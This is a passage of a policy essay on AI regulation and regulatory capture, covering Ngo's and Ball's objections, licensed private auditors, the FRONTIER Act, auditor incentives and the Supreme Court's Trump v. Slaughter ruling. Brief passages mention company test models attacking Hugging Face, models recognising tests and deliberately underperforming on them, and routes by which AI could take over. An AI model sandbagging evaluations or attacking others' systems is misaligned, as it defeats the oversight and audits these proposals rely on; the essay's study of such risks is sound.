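In the comments on Tabarrok's essay, Richard Ngo wrote that the kind of regulation the most worried people want has a significant chance of causing an existential catastrophe itself. He thought this could happen through totalitarianism, or because governments might be worse than companies at alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably hold to the values its makers intend.

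Ngo thought this would divide people who had been natural allies. Suppose a law would remove the danger from AI completely but carry a 15% chance of permanent tyranny. To someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 80%, that is a bargain. To someone who puts it at 10%, the law is more dangerous than the AI. (The 15% is only for illustration. Ngo said he wasn't sure how high the chance was.)

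He also borrowed the researcher Scott Garrabrant's principle that people who think everything is doomed should try not to mess anything up. If they are right, humanity probably loses whatever they do. Their best hope is that they are wrong, and in that case nobody wants them taking "big unilateral risk-seeking actions".

A made-up example illustrates when this is good advice. Suppose you are 80% confident in a pessimistic view that gives humanity a 5% chance of survival, and 20% confident in an optimistic view that gives it 90%. A drastic law would raise the 5% to 10% if the pessimistic view is right, but lower the 90% to 60% if the optimistic view is right. The overall chance of survival would fall from 22% to 20%, so Garrabrant's caution is justified even though you are fairly sure of the pessimistic view. But if the law would raise the 5% to 25%, the overall chance would rise to 32%, and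 caution would be a mistake. In this example, the law improves the overall chance only if it adds more than 7.5 percentage points in the pessimistic case.

Kokotajlo's comparison of regulation to surgery on a dying patient depends on regulation helping enough to justify its risks. He also said he wanted a few targeted rules, not more regulation in general. He asked which proposals people were seriously advocating had a significant chance of leading to totalitarianism or incompetent alignment work. Ngo didn't name one in the thread, though Kokotajlo's own most ambitious idea, a single United Nations project for all AGI research, looks like a candidate.

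Garrabrant's principle was about unilateral actions, and a law that a legislature debates and passes in public is hardly unilateral. The principle applies much more naturally to an official who can shut down a company because of a private conviction.

Both of Ngo's routes to catastrophe may also exist without regulation. Wei Dai wrote that he had arguably lived under totalitarianism and that his parents definitely had. He thought AGI itself made totalitarianism more likely, and supported a pause partly to gain time to prevent it. Another commenter pointed out that governments already know about AI and can work on it whether or not they regulate companies. Stopping them from doing alignment badly would require a law.

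In a later talk to an effective altruism conference in Boston, Ngo put his worry about regulation into a wider account of politics. He said that people who care about AI safety now have enough influence to do serious damage, as he thinks environmentalists did when they blocked nuclear power. They might, for example, hold up research by restricting open models, or make it easier for an AI to take over by putting all AI under central control. He divided them into those who want central control because they fear anarchy, in which any small group could build a biological weapon, and those who want to spread control more widely because they fear a few officials or companies will take over everyone's AI. He thought both camps had reasonable points but leaned towards the second, because he sees bureaucracy growing everywhere with little to check it.

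He was right to tell his audience to discount his claims somewhat. He showed a chart of the American economy outgrowing Europe's and blamed the gap mainly on regulation. Between 2000 and 2022 the American economy grew by about 55% and the European Union's by about 35%, but population growth explains nearly all of the difference, since the American population grew by about 20% and the EU's by about 5%. His fear of central control doesn't depend on that chart, but his claim that regulation has already held back whole economies needs better evidence.

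### Safety work that suits the inspector

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* uses four very short stories to illustrate a more ordinary kind of failure, inside companies and agencies. The stories are meant as patterns rather than predictions.

In the first scenario, Alice works on the safety team of an AI company that needs approval from a fictional federal regulator. The company's new model is slightly worse than the old one at recognising people with partly shaved heads, facial tattoos or heavy piercings, which breaks the regulator's rules on equal treatment. Alice doesn't think this matters much. The model has passed the standard safety checks, but she is worried about some of its abilities that nobody has explored properly. Congress passed the rules before the techniques that worry her were invented, and everybody knows the rules are out of date. Her manager tells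 her to fix the face recognition and work on nothing else, or lose her job.

A rule can lead a company's safety experts to spend their time on whatever the regulator has learned to measure, even if nobody has captured the agency and every official means well. The company may still have as many safety staff as it did before the rule, and on paper it may comply with the law.

The second story is about what officials can easily understand. A small group asks for computing power for a harmless experiment on how models work inside, and the regulator refuses. It approves requests from big AI companies and defence contractors because they have long-standing relationships with the government and their requests fit the form. One of the researchers explains that a coalition with incompatible aims created the agency, so it has procedures but no coherent goal. In one of the other two stories, a US ban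 drives research into countries that care less about safety. In the other, a licensing rule wipes out freely available models and leaves everyone buying from a few giant companies.

Alice's story doesn't prove anything, and it is less one-sided than it looks. Her manager has been shielding her for weeks from a boss who wants the model released. Without a regulator, the company might have released the model sooner and moved her to the next one. A safety case of the kind Carlsmith proposes might have helped her, because it isn't a fixed list of checks, but someone at the regulator would still have to understand her concern.

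There is better evidence that rules stay in place after the reasons for them have gone. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that many proposed rules applied only to models above a certain size or training cost. Developers then found that extra training at a later stage brought large gains, which led to reasoning models. These were plainly at the frontier, but many of the thresholds would have missed them. Fixed thresholds also cover more small developers over time, because an ordinary model today would have been a frontier model a few years ago.

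According to the summary in *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*, the economist similarly argues against extensive regulation, citing past attempts to predict and control a technology's effects on society.

### One agency that everyone wants to influence

Dean Ball published the *Framework* in April 2025. He then spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2026 he joined OpenAI to build a team on frontier AI policy, as he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. Because the *Framework* came first, working at OpenAI doesn't explain why he made its argument.

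Ball takes seriously the usual worry that AI companies will capture their regulator, but he thinks most of the lobbyists would come from elsewhere. AI threatens the income of schools and universities, doctors, banks, lawyers, media companies and many other professions, which include some of the most powerful interest groups in the United States. If one agency had authority over every frontier model, each of these groups could get what it wanted by influencing that agency. A profession might, for instance, ask the agency to require that a licensed human review any AI output that competes with its members' work. Ball cites a Nevada Senate bill as an example of what such a rule might look like.

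These groups may all be indifferent to AI safety. Their rules could make AI slower to develop and less useful without making it safer.

Ball thinks such conflicts are political, so elected legislators should settle them openly instead of leaving them to a supposedly technical agency. This is hard to reconcile with Tabarrok's evidence, since the people asking about Garth Brooks's royalties were senators. There are at least many legislatures, each with many members, and their votes are public. But a group that can win over an agency may also be able to win over a committee. Ball admits that these pressures will appear however governments regulate AI, and claims only that a single regulator for such a general technology makes them worse.

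Ball also has practical objections. Agencies are slow to adopt new technology, and a body that oversees AI will probably need to use AI itself. Congress may also underfund an agency that both parties support. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls on AI chips, has bipartisan backing, but Ball reports that it is underfunded and relies on outdated computer systems. CAISI's small budget suggests that he was right to worry. His concern about staffing is less convincing, since he grants that the American and British AI institutes managed to hire able people despite government pay.

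Finally, companies may be unwilling to share sensitive information with an agency that could later use it against them. Ball thinks a neutral private body could get this information more easily, and points to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that already arranges such exchanges. Companies might well tell the forum more, but the public would then depend on the industry to pass on anything alarming.

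### Who decides what counts as aligned

By 2026 Ball had added an objection that would apply even to a well-funded agency that no lobbyist could influence. Ball's *2023* divides alignment into three problems: how to make an AI hold to a set of values, what those values should be, and who in a society gets to choose them. He thinks developers can't avoid taking positions on ethics and even politics when they train a model, and that alignment is therefore a form of expression protected by the First Amendment. A government that decided what counts as "aligned" would be deciding what values people's AI systems may have. Ball doesn't extend this argument to everything AI companies do, and says he wouldn't defend data centres on free-speech grounds.

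In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues that policymakers have moved quickly to limit AI companies, but the government's power to punish those companies has few clear limits. He says this puts protected expression at risk.

This is a strong objection to officials choosing a chatbot's moral or political outlook, but a much weaker one to a rule that a company must keep its test models from breaking into other people's computers, because a regulator can enforce that rule without any view on what the models should believe.

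Ball expects markets to solve much of the technical problem of alignment. Customers have to trust an AI's judgement to let it negotiate a contract or write code, so Ball argues that companies can't sell an AI without aligning it, and he compares alignment to a car's powertrain rather than its airbags. That gives companies a good reason to align the models they sell, but they hadn't yet sold the models behind the attacks of summer 2026. Ball also warns that nobody knows how well today's methods will work on much more capable systems.

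His confidence that the state needn't step in rests mostly on his view that a superintelligence could not gain power by reasoning alone. He argues that much useful knowledge comes only from slow experiments, and that much of the rest is scattered among people and firms who keep it to themselves. He says that if he thought an AI could develop advanced nanotechnology overnight, he too would support a ban on AI development. So he and Yudkowsky disagree about AI at least as much as about government.

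One reader replied that Ball had set the bar far too high, because an AI could take over without predicting where every river will run in fifty years. It would be enough for AI systems to do all the work that humans now do, then gain power through ordinary politics, factories and biological weapons. Humans run a complicated economy with scattered knowledge and slow experiments, so those limits can't rule out machines that do it too. The argument from these limits seems to me the weakest part of Ball's case, and a lot depends on it.

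### What the sceptics would accept

Nearly all of these writers accept some state action. Tabarrok allows that governments might set some reasonable rules against misuse, and his complaint that they ignore a carbon tax suggests he would welcome a policy that made companies pay for the harm they cause. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) accepts broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry. It opposes public ownership, which would let the government profit from the companies it was supposed to restrain. Thierer's objection covers both Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government own half of the large AI companies and the Trump administration's early talks about taking shares in them.

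Winter and Bullock would avoid heavy regulation for now but build up the government's ability to regulate well later. Their approach addresses Ball's complaint about weak agencies more directly than keeping those agencies out of AI governance does.

Ball accepts more government action than his reputation suggests. He would enforce existing laws against fraud and other crimes that people commit with AI. Wiblin's *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* lists transparency requirements and whistleblower protection among the steps Ball would take early, because they help in almost any future. The list also includes biosecurity and cybersecurity, where specific technical solutions exist. Ball considers an AI-designed biological weapon the one plausible route to extinction. Where rules are needed, he would apply them to whole companies instead of to models above a certain size. He would also have governments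 license private bodies to oversee AI developers that choose to take part. But in *What Should Be Done* (2026), he criticises the president's supposedly voluntary testing programme of June 2026, which in his view amounted to "de facto involuntary licensing".

He thinks a democratic government should respond to what its people want, and that imposing a guess about the future on millions of people takes more confidence than betting on it privately. He most fears getting locked into a bad arrangement. Waiting for harm before acting is sensible when people can learn from the harm and recover, but it is a poor plan for anyone who thinks people might not recover from the first serious failure.

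Ngo wants AI regulation to have strong checks and balances, which he thinks should become more like a constitution as AI grows more powerful. An agency that can simply approve or veto a model wouldn't satisfy him. He would accept state action if both the people who fear anarchy and the people who fear central control could trust the arrangement, but he admits he doesn't yet know what it would look like.

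## The case for state power under built-in limits

Several people have tried to design arrangements that both of Ngo's camps could trust. They would let the state compel AI developers but would divide that power, attach conditions to it or make it expire, so that a company or faction that captures one part doesn't get the rest. Their proposals combine a few such limits, each of which prevents some kinds of capture and misuse but not others.

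### Auditors with a government licence

The most fully developed proposal is for private auditors licensed by the government. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that these auditors are needed because current regulation has two weaknesses. Legislatures and agencies struggle to turn broad goals into technical requirements, so they usually leave the details to industry standards bodies. Many of those details also involve value judgements that voters never asked an industry body to make, such as how much public health to risk for a more efficient service. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, first published the idea in 2019. Anthropic would have to buy the service they propose.

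A regulatory market works like this:

1. The government decides what results it wants. It can set a number, such as how many fraudulent payments a bank's AI may approve, or a principle, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve those results.
3. The government makes AI companies buy the services of a licensed regulator.
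4. The regulators write requirements, monitor the companies and penalise violations, while competing with one another for customers.
5. The government audits the regulators against the results it asked for.

Hadfield and Clark hope that competition will produce inspection tools that no agency would build, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions. A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries, which might be easier than getting those countries to agree on one detailed standard.

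Regulatory markets make it harder for companies or professions to get their way by influencing a single agency's technical staff, because elected politicians set the goals and competing firms choose the methods. They also help with state capacity, since private firms can pay engineers market salaries. But they work best where failures are common enough to count. A government can check how many fraudulent payments got through last year, but it can't check a regulator's record on preventing human extinction. It would have to judge the regulator's methods instead, and its lack of expertise in judging methods was the original problem. Hadfield and Clark say that regulatory markets won't suit every case.

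Ball's version is voluntary. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a developer may choose to meet a heightened standard of care, which a government-authorised private body checks. In return, people can't sue the developer in tort over what its customers do with its models. Governments would authorise several such bodies, and developers could also stay out and remain exposed to lawsuits. If a faction took over one body and made absurd demands, developers would soon leave it. The weakness is that the most reckless company may prefer to stay out, while a company that joins has less fear of lawsuits to restrain it. But the protection covers only customer misuse, so it wouldn't have applied to the companies whose own test models attacked Hugging Face.

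The US Congress is considering a compulsory version. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent verification organisation, a private auditor licensed by CAISI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office. In July the two members introduced a revised version of the auditing rules as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

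The July bill requires licensed auditors only for "very large" developers. A developer qualifies if, over three years, it has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development, and if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That count includes later rounds of training, so the threshold would cover the reasoning models that Ball says earlier thresholds missed.

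An applicant for an auditor's license submits its methods to a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, who must find the methods adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The developer hires a licensed auditor and gives it unredacted access, including to models that only the developer's staff use. At least every six months, the auditor reports to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the developer can't hold back a bad report. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do, and the auditor then has seven days to say whether that is enough. If an auditor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

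Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls this the most promising proposal to date, partly because it doesn't freeze detailed technical standards into law. But that flexibility gives auditors very wide discretion. They have to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor who expects a model to cure several diseases could approve it despite a worrying chance of disaster, and outsiders would find it hard to prove the judgement corrupt.

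The auditors also can't force developers to follow their recommendations. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the June draft would require companies to have an auditor but not to follow its recommendations. The July bill would fine a developer for failing to answer its auditor, but doesn't expressly require the developer to take the auditor's advice.

### Who pays the auditor, and for what

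Auditors need an incentive to look hard for problems, and obvious ways of providing one can backfire. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, studied this with evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread when players copy the most successful ones. In their model, a private regulator first chooses whether to invest in good staff and tools. It can catch companies that neglect safety only if it invests, and even then it may miss some. Companies see whether the regulator has invested before they choose how to behave. Neglecting safety gets a product to market sooner, but a company that gets caught has to slow down.

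Careful work costs the regulator one unit more than it earns from companies, so without government money it would be careless. Suppose the government offers two units per company, and suppose a careful regulator is good enough at detection that companies behave safely when they face one and unsafely when they don't. The regulator's profit then depends on what the government pays for:

| The government pays for | Careful regulator, safe company | Careless regulator, unsafe company |
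|---|---|---|
| Every company it oversees | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 |
| Every unsafe company it catches | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Every company, unless it missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 |

Flat pay rewards careless regulators. Paying regulators for each company they catch misbehaving, which Bova and colleagues call "Bounty Incentives", does no better here, because a careful regulator deters companies from breaking the rules and then has nobody to catch. Only the last scheme, "Vigilant Incentives", makes careful regulation more profitable than careless regulation.

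The zero in the bottom right-hand corner is correct only if the government always discovers what a careless regulator missed. If the government discovers it with probability *q*, the careless regulator can expect 2 × (1 − *q*), and being careful pays better only when *q* is above one half. More generally, the payment multiplied by the chance of discovery has to exceed the extra cost of careful work. A regulatory market therefore still needs a competent government, as Bova and colleagues stress. They also advise against very generous payments, since vigilant regulators would slow companies down for little benefit if the risks turned out to be low.

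The model matches each company with a regulator, so no company can shop around for a lenient one. Before 2008, banks that turned mortgages into bonds could choose which agency rated the bonds and paid its fee, while US rules had made ratings from a few recognised agencies almost indispensable. Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Of the mortgage securities that got the top rating in 2006, 83% later lost it. Part of the failure was that the agencies badly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once, but an agency that used gloomier assumptions would have lost business to one that didn't.

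The FRONTIER Act also lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. Every large developer needs a separate yearly audit of whether it follows its own published safety plan, and for that audit the bill forbids payment that depends on the result and any financial interest between the two firms. Licensed auditors have the harder job of judging whether the plan is any good, but the bill leaves their conflict-of-interest rules to the under secretary, who could write weak ones if captured. Even when the fee is fixed, a company can hire a more agreeable auditor the next year.

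The main threat to a lazy auditor is losing its licence. The under secretary must revoke it if a model the auditor verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the auditor had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This is close to a vigilant incentive, except that the reward is future business rather than a government payment. Suppose a licence is worth $50 million in future profit, and skimping on audits saves $5 million a year. An auditor that cared only about money would stay careful if skimping brought at least a 10% chance each year of losing the licence. Catastrophes are far too rare to create that much risk. The under secretary could create it by ordering repeat assessments, which the bill allows at any time, but only with enough good staff and the will to use them.

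Courts would add little to the checks on auditors. A licensed auditor would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries resulting from its own wilful misconduct. This immunity is defensible, because few firms would audit frontier models if one missed flaw could bankrupt them. But the credit-rating agencies also had little to fear from courts, where they successfully defended many ratings as opinions protected by free speech.

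Economists have tested a better arrangement. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported it as just under the legal limit when it was above. Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment, published in 2013, that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were far less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution. Smokestacks are easier to measure than AI models, but Congress could copy the random assignment and the central fund without knowing anything about AI. Random assignment wouldn't do much, though, if there were only two or three licensed auditors. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, Congress's own auditor, to report each year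 on how many there are and how independent they seem.

### Keeping the approver away from the builder

A licensing office can also have a stake in the products it licenses. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors until Congress split it up in 1974 and gave the licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Carlsmith's certifier follows the same idea, since it would build no AI of its own. This separation guards against a kind of capture that can happen without any company's involvement, because officials who run a project will be tempted to approve it. That temptation is a serious objection to having one body both run a single world AGI project and decide whether it is safe.

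CAISI doesn't build frontier models, but it belongs to a department whose job is to promote American business. Transformer reports that this has led some members of Congress to consider moving it to the Department of Energy, State or War. The War Department would be an odd choice for avoiding a conflict of interest, since it wants powerful AI for its own use. The Energy Department has its own ties to AI companies through supercomputing agreements.

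Separation can also make a regulator too cautious. For example, an agency that only approves reactors takes the blame for a meltdown but gets little credit for cheap electricity. The FRONTIER Act partly corrects for this by requiring auditors to weigh benefits, but that requirement also makes its test elastic, as described above.

More seriously, the bill's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from the "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so the bill would do little about the military and police uses that worry Tabarrok.

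### An emergency power that runs out

The FRONTIER Act includes one very strong power, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a frontier model on finding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This would apply even to a model that a company uses only internally. Breaking the order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who broke it deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years.

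Most of the limits on this power are meant to stop a faction from abusing it. A first, provisional order needs only a preliminary judgement, but it lapses after at most 45 days. To continue it, the secretary has to publish a final order with written reasons. The final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a fresh finding, so an order could last at most 135 days before its first renewal. The secretary also has to tell Congress about each order within three days, say what would end it, and lift it when the danger has passed.

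A vindictive secretary could still do damage within these limits. Until the final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order. The company could ask for a hearing, but the secretary would hold it or choose the person who did. Keeping a product off the market for 45 days during its launch might be enough to punish the company, and privately threatening to do so might be enough to pressure it without an order. However, the bill bars the secretary from issuing a second provisional order on the same facts.

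The bill also makes this procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could challenge any other attempt in court. But the clause covers only restrictions made for that reason, so a president who cited foreign access to a model, as in the export order that made Anthropic disable two models in June 2026, could argue that it didn't apply.

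Expiry dates, written reasons and hearings don't help if the secretary is too friendly to a company, because they make it harder to stop a model and a captured secretary wouldn't try to stop one. Congress would hear about every order issued, but not necessarily about auditors' warnings that the secretary ignored. Requiring the secretary to report those warnings too would be an easy improvement.

### Duties that leave little to decide

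Kokotajlo's minimum, a duty to tell the public what is going on inside AI companies, relies less on anybody's good judgement. Anyone can check whether a company has posted a document on its website, so a captured agency can't quietly excuse it from publishing. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Every frontier developer would also have to publish a report on each new model by the day it is released. Serious incidents would have to be reported to the government within 72 hours, down from 15 days in the June draft.

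The exceptions restore officials' discretion. Companies may black out trade secrets, security details and much else, as long as they explain why and give the under secretary the full version. If another official thinks an auditor's report is too heavily redacted, the under secretary decides. Incident reports are confidential, and the public would learn about them mainly through an anonymised yearly summary, first due in January 2028. Secrecy is sensible for a report that explains how to steal a model, but it also leaves the public dependent on a few officials to act on what they read.

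An employee can get around all of them. Under the June draft, an AI company that retaliated against a whistleblower would have to offer the job back and pay double the lost wages, plus damages and legal fees. But the draft protects only reports of violations of federal AI law. Alice, the safety worker in the short story, was worried about abilities that the official checks ignored, so she might have had no violation to report. Winter and Bullock would protect reports of risks to public safety or national security, which would be more likely to cover her concerns. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section.

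Sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, address Ball's fear of being locked into a bad arrangement. They also favour whoever benefits when the law ends, since blocking a renewal is usually easier than repealing a law. If the sunset applied to the safety duties, the AI industry would only have to wait for them to expire. The June draft applied it to preemption, the part that overrides state laws on AI development, so states would have regained their powers after three years unless Congress acted. The FRONTIER Act overrides a narrower set of state rules, on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but with no end date.

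The states would keep a role as enforcers. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, defends this arrangement because the federal government then "isn't a single point of failure". State attorneys general could choose to receive incident and audit reports, and each could sue a company for fines of up to $1 million a day. A company would have to win over many officials from both parties to escape enforcement.

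The US attorney general could still block state enforcement. When the attorney general sues over a violation, state cases about the same violation have to wait, and they can resume only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits. An attorney general who wanted to protect a company could therefore stop the states by filing a weak case early and losing it. The states also couldn't write stricter rules of their own on these subjects. Having several enforcers helps if the federal government fails to enforce the standard, but not if it sets the standard too low.

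### Building the capacity first

Limits on a power are of little use if the government is too incompetent to exercise it. Winter and Bullock argue that institutions take years to build, so a government that waits until the dangers of AI are obvious will have to improvise. They want the government to spend money now on expertise, secure reporting channels and the ability to test models. They also want definitions that officials can update faster than Congress can amend a law.

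The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. This answers Ball's complaint that fixed thresholds cover more small developers over time, and it stops a zealous official from extending the law to companies that Congress never meant to cover. But if better algorithms let someone train a dangerous model with less computation, the under secretary couldn't lower the threshold to cover it. An under secretary who favoured the industry could also raise the thresholds until they exempted almost everybody.

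Winter and Bullock's plan, which they call "radical optionality" because it keeps a government's options open, has a similar difficulty, since the next government inherits those options. An office that can read every company's secret reports is just as useful to a faction looking for a company to pressure. The parts of the plan that give officials knowledge are the safest, and any that give them wide discretion are harder to defend.

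In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) tries to narrow that discretion with formulas borrowed from banking regulation. After 2008, regulators began to watch for risks building up across all banks as well as checking whether each one was sound. AI has similar risks. A trick that gets past one company's safeguards may work on similar systems elsewhere, and an auditor who sees only one company could miss the pattern. Mehta would have a public coordinator collect reports on the models that companies use internally and send the reports to specialist groups that had agreed in advance how to respond. The coordinator could also accept reports from private auditors, so the proposal is compatible with regulatory markets.

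One formula estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do by multiplying its training computation by two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how freely the model can act and one for how many systems it can reach. Another counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighting each hour by the tester's independence and access. In Mehta's illustrative figures, full access to the model's internals has a weight of 1 and ordinary use from outside has a weight of 0.2. Suppose a company's own team, with an independence weight of 0.3, and a fully independent team each spend 1,000 hours testing, but only the company's team has full access. The company's team scores 300 and the independent team scores 200. With only ordinary use, outside testers need five times as many hours to earn the score they would get with full access. Low scores would trigger stricter controls,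 such as isolating the model from networks or slowing its deployment.

Formulas like these make favouritism visible. If two companies have the same score and only one has to isolate its model, the coordinator has to justify the difference. Mehta would also publish an index of how fast AI capabilities are growing, with safeguards meant to tighten when it surges. Officials could depart from the index but would have to address it in public. The obvious way to capture such a system is to influence how the formulas' weights are set. Mehta describes the weights as placeholders, and a company would gain a lot by persuading whoever sets them to give its own testers a weight of 0.6. A model could itself game a third score, which measures how consistently it behaves under pressure, because some models can recognise tests and deliberately underperform on them.

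Banking also gives some reason to doubt that such rules last. Mehta points out that in 2023 US regulators tightened the process for designating a financial company as systemically important, and in 2026 they proposed partly reversing the change.

### What a law would do for CAISI

All these schemes need a competent central office, and CAISI is the most obvious candidate. It has respected technical staff but, as Transformer reports, no company or agency is legally required to listen to it. Its tasks aren't set by statute either, so an administration can rewrite them or sideline the office, as the events of 2026 showed.

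A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish and help its staff plan careers there. Obernolte's bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would provide that statute but leave CAISI's work much the same. The June draft of the Great American AI Act went further. It would have had CAISI license the auditors, let it pay technical experts above the normal government scale, and authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, counting its regular budget and half of a two-year loan. UK AISI has more than three times as many staff.

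Congress still has to appropriate the authorised funds each year, though, so a faction could underfund the office without amending the statute. According to Transformer, members tried to bring the AI Security and Innovation Act closer to $100 million, but a House rule limited them to the $20 million ceiling set by the appropriations committee. The June draft would also have let CAISI charge fees to auditors and large developers, which would make it depend less on Congress and more on the industry.

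Moving CAISI out of NIST, its parent institute, would bring it closer to the commerce secretary. NIST writes voluntary standards, and companies cooperate with it partly because it can't punish them. An office that licenses auditors is already something like a regulator and might fit poorly there. But the move would also make CAISI a more tempting target for capture than it is as a technical office deep inside a standards institute. The AI Security and Innovation Act would only commission a study of the move. The FRONTIER Act gives the licensing job to the new under secretary and doesn't mention CAISI. The commerce secretary appoints the under secretary and can issue an emergency order after consulting them, even if they disagree.

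Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act in June. The larger draft did worse. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described a White House sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Prominent AI safety groups rejected the draft because it would override state laws, and one ran advertisements against Trahan. In *The Flood*, Leicht thinks the safety gains were real. He accepts that the groups had reasons to hold out for a better deal, but worries that such treatment will discourage other politicians from trying.

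The FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption looks like an attempt to meet that objection. The bill went to two House committees on 23 July. In August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee vote in September and, after the attack on Hugging Face, for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

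### Officials a president can dismiss

For most of a century, Congress could also protect a regulator by putting a commission in charge and allowing the president to dismiss the commissioners only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this for the Federal Trade Commission in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled that decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, had sued after President Trump dismissed her. The Court held 6–3 that her protection against dismissal violated the separation of powers, because the Constitution gives executive power to the president. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that presidents may now dismiss the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will.

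Slaughter had argued that independence lets commissioners decide cases on the facts. The opposing argument is that voters can't correct officials whom no elected person can remove, which should trouble anyone who worries about a captured agency. At-will dismissal lets a reforming president remove commissioners who have grown too close to an industry, but it also lets a president remove those who haven't. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* predicts that policy will swing more from one administration to the next.

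The Court left some exceptions. In a companion case, *Trump v. Cook*, it let a member of the Federal Reserve's board stay in office while she fought her dismissal, and referred to the Fed's "unique historical status and role". A new AI commission would have no such history. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts, in the majority opinion, also named the federal courts as an example of offices without executive power. The Court left open whether a president can dismiss the heads of agencies in the legislative branch.

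CAISI isn't directly affected, since its head never had this protection. But Congress can no longer expect to provide it by turning CAISI into a commission on the old model. An AI office inside the legislative branch might keep its independence, and could test models and publish the results. It probably couldn't issue binding orders, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws.

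The ruling makes the other devices more valuable, because a president can't dismiss a private auditor, a state attorney general or a federal judge. The auditors are the most exposed, since they need a licence from an under secretary who answers to the president's cabinet. The FRONTIER Act lists the findings that require the under secretary to revoke a licence, and an auditor who lost one on a pretext could probably challenge the decision in court. It would be easier for the under secretary to refuse licences to awkward applicants than to revoke them later, because the under secretary has to find every element of an applicant's plan adequate and could always find fault with one.

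## How industry bends AI policy, and in which direction

How well these limits hold depends on how hard AI companies push against them and what the companies want. George Stigler's 1971 article explains how an industry can get its way in a democracy even when almost everyone else loses.

### Small losses and large gains

Suppose a rule would be worth $100 million to each of five firms and would cost each of 330 million people $3 in higher prices. The firms would gain $500 million and the public would lose $990 million, leaving the country as a whole $490 million worse off. If everyone understood the rule and voted on it, it would lose overwhelmingly.

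But learning about the rule takes time that most people value at more than $3, and one person's letter to Congress will almost certainly not decide the matter. A firm with $100 million at stake can hire a team of lobbyists. If a campaign costs $20 million, any one of the five firms would profit from paying for all of it. The public could outspend them if each person gave ten cents, but somebody would have to collect the money, and each person would do better to let the others pay.

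The number of firms sharing a gain matters as much as its size. If 5,000 firms shared the same $500 million, each would gain $100,000 and none would fund the campaign alone. Stigler took this point from the economist Mancur Olson, as ProMarket explains. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so they should find it easy to organise.

Politicians have little reason to correct the imbalance. Stigler argues in *The theory of economic regulation* that a representative who turns down ten large industries will face all ten working to elect somebody else. The voters who each lose a few dollars won't offset that opposition, because the political system tends to "disregard the lesser preferences of majorities and minorities".

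Stigler also concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control who may enter it. In his day, quotas on imported oil cost Americans about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have been just as well off with $2.5 billion in cash, but it preferred quotas because a cash subsidy would have attracted new refiners, who would have wanted a share.

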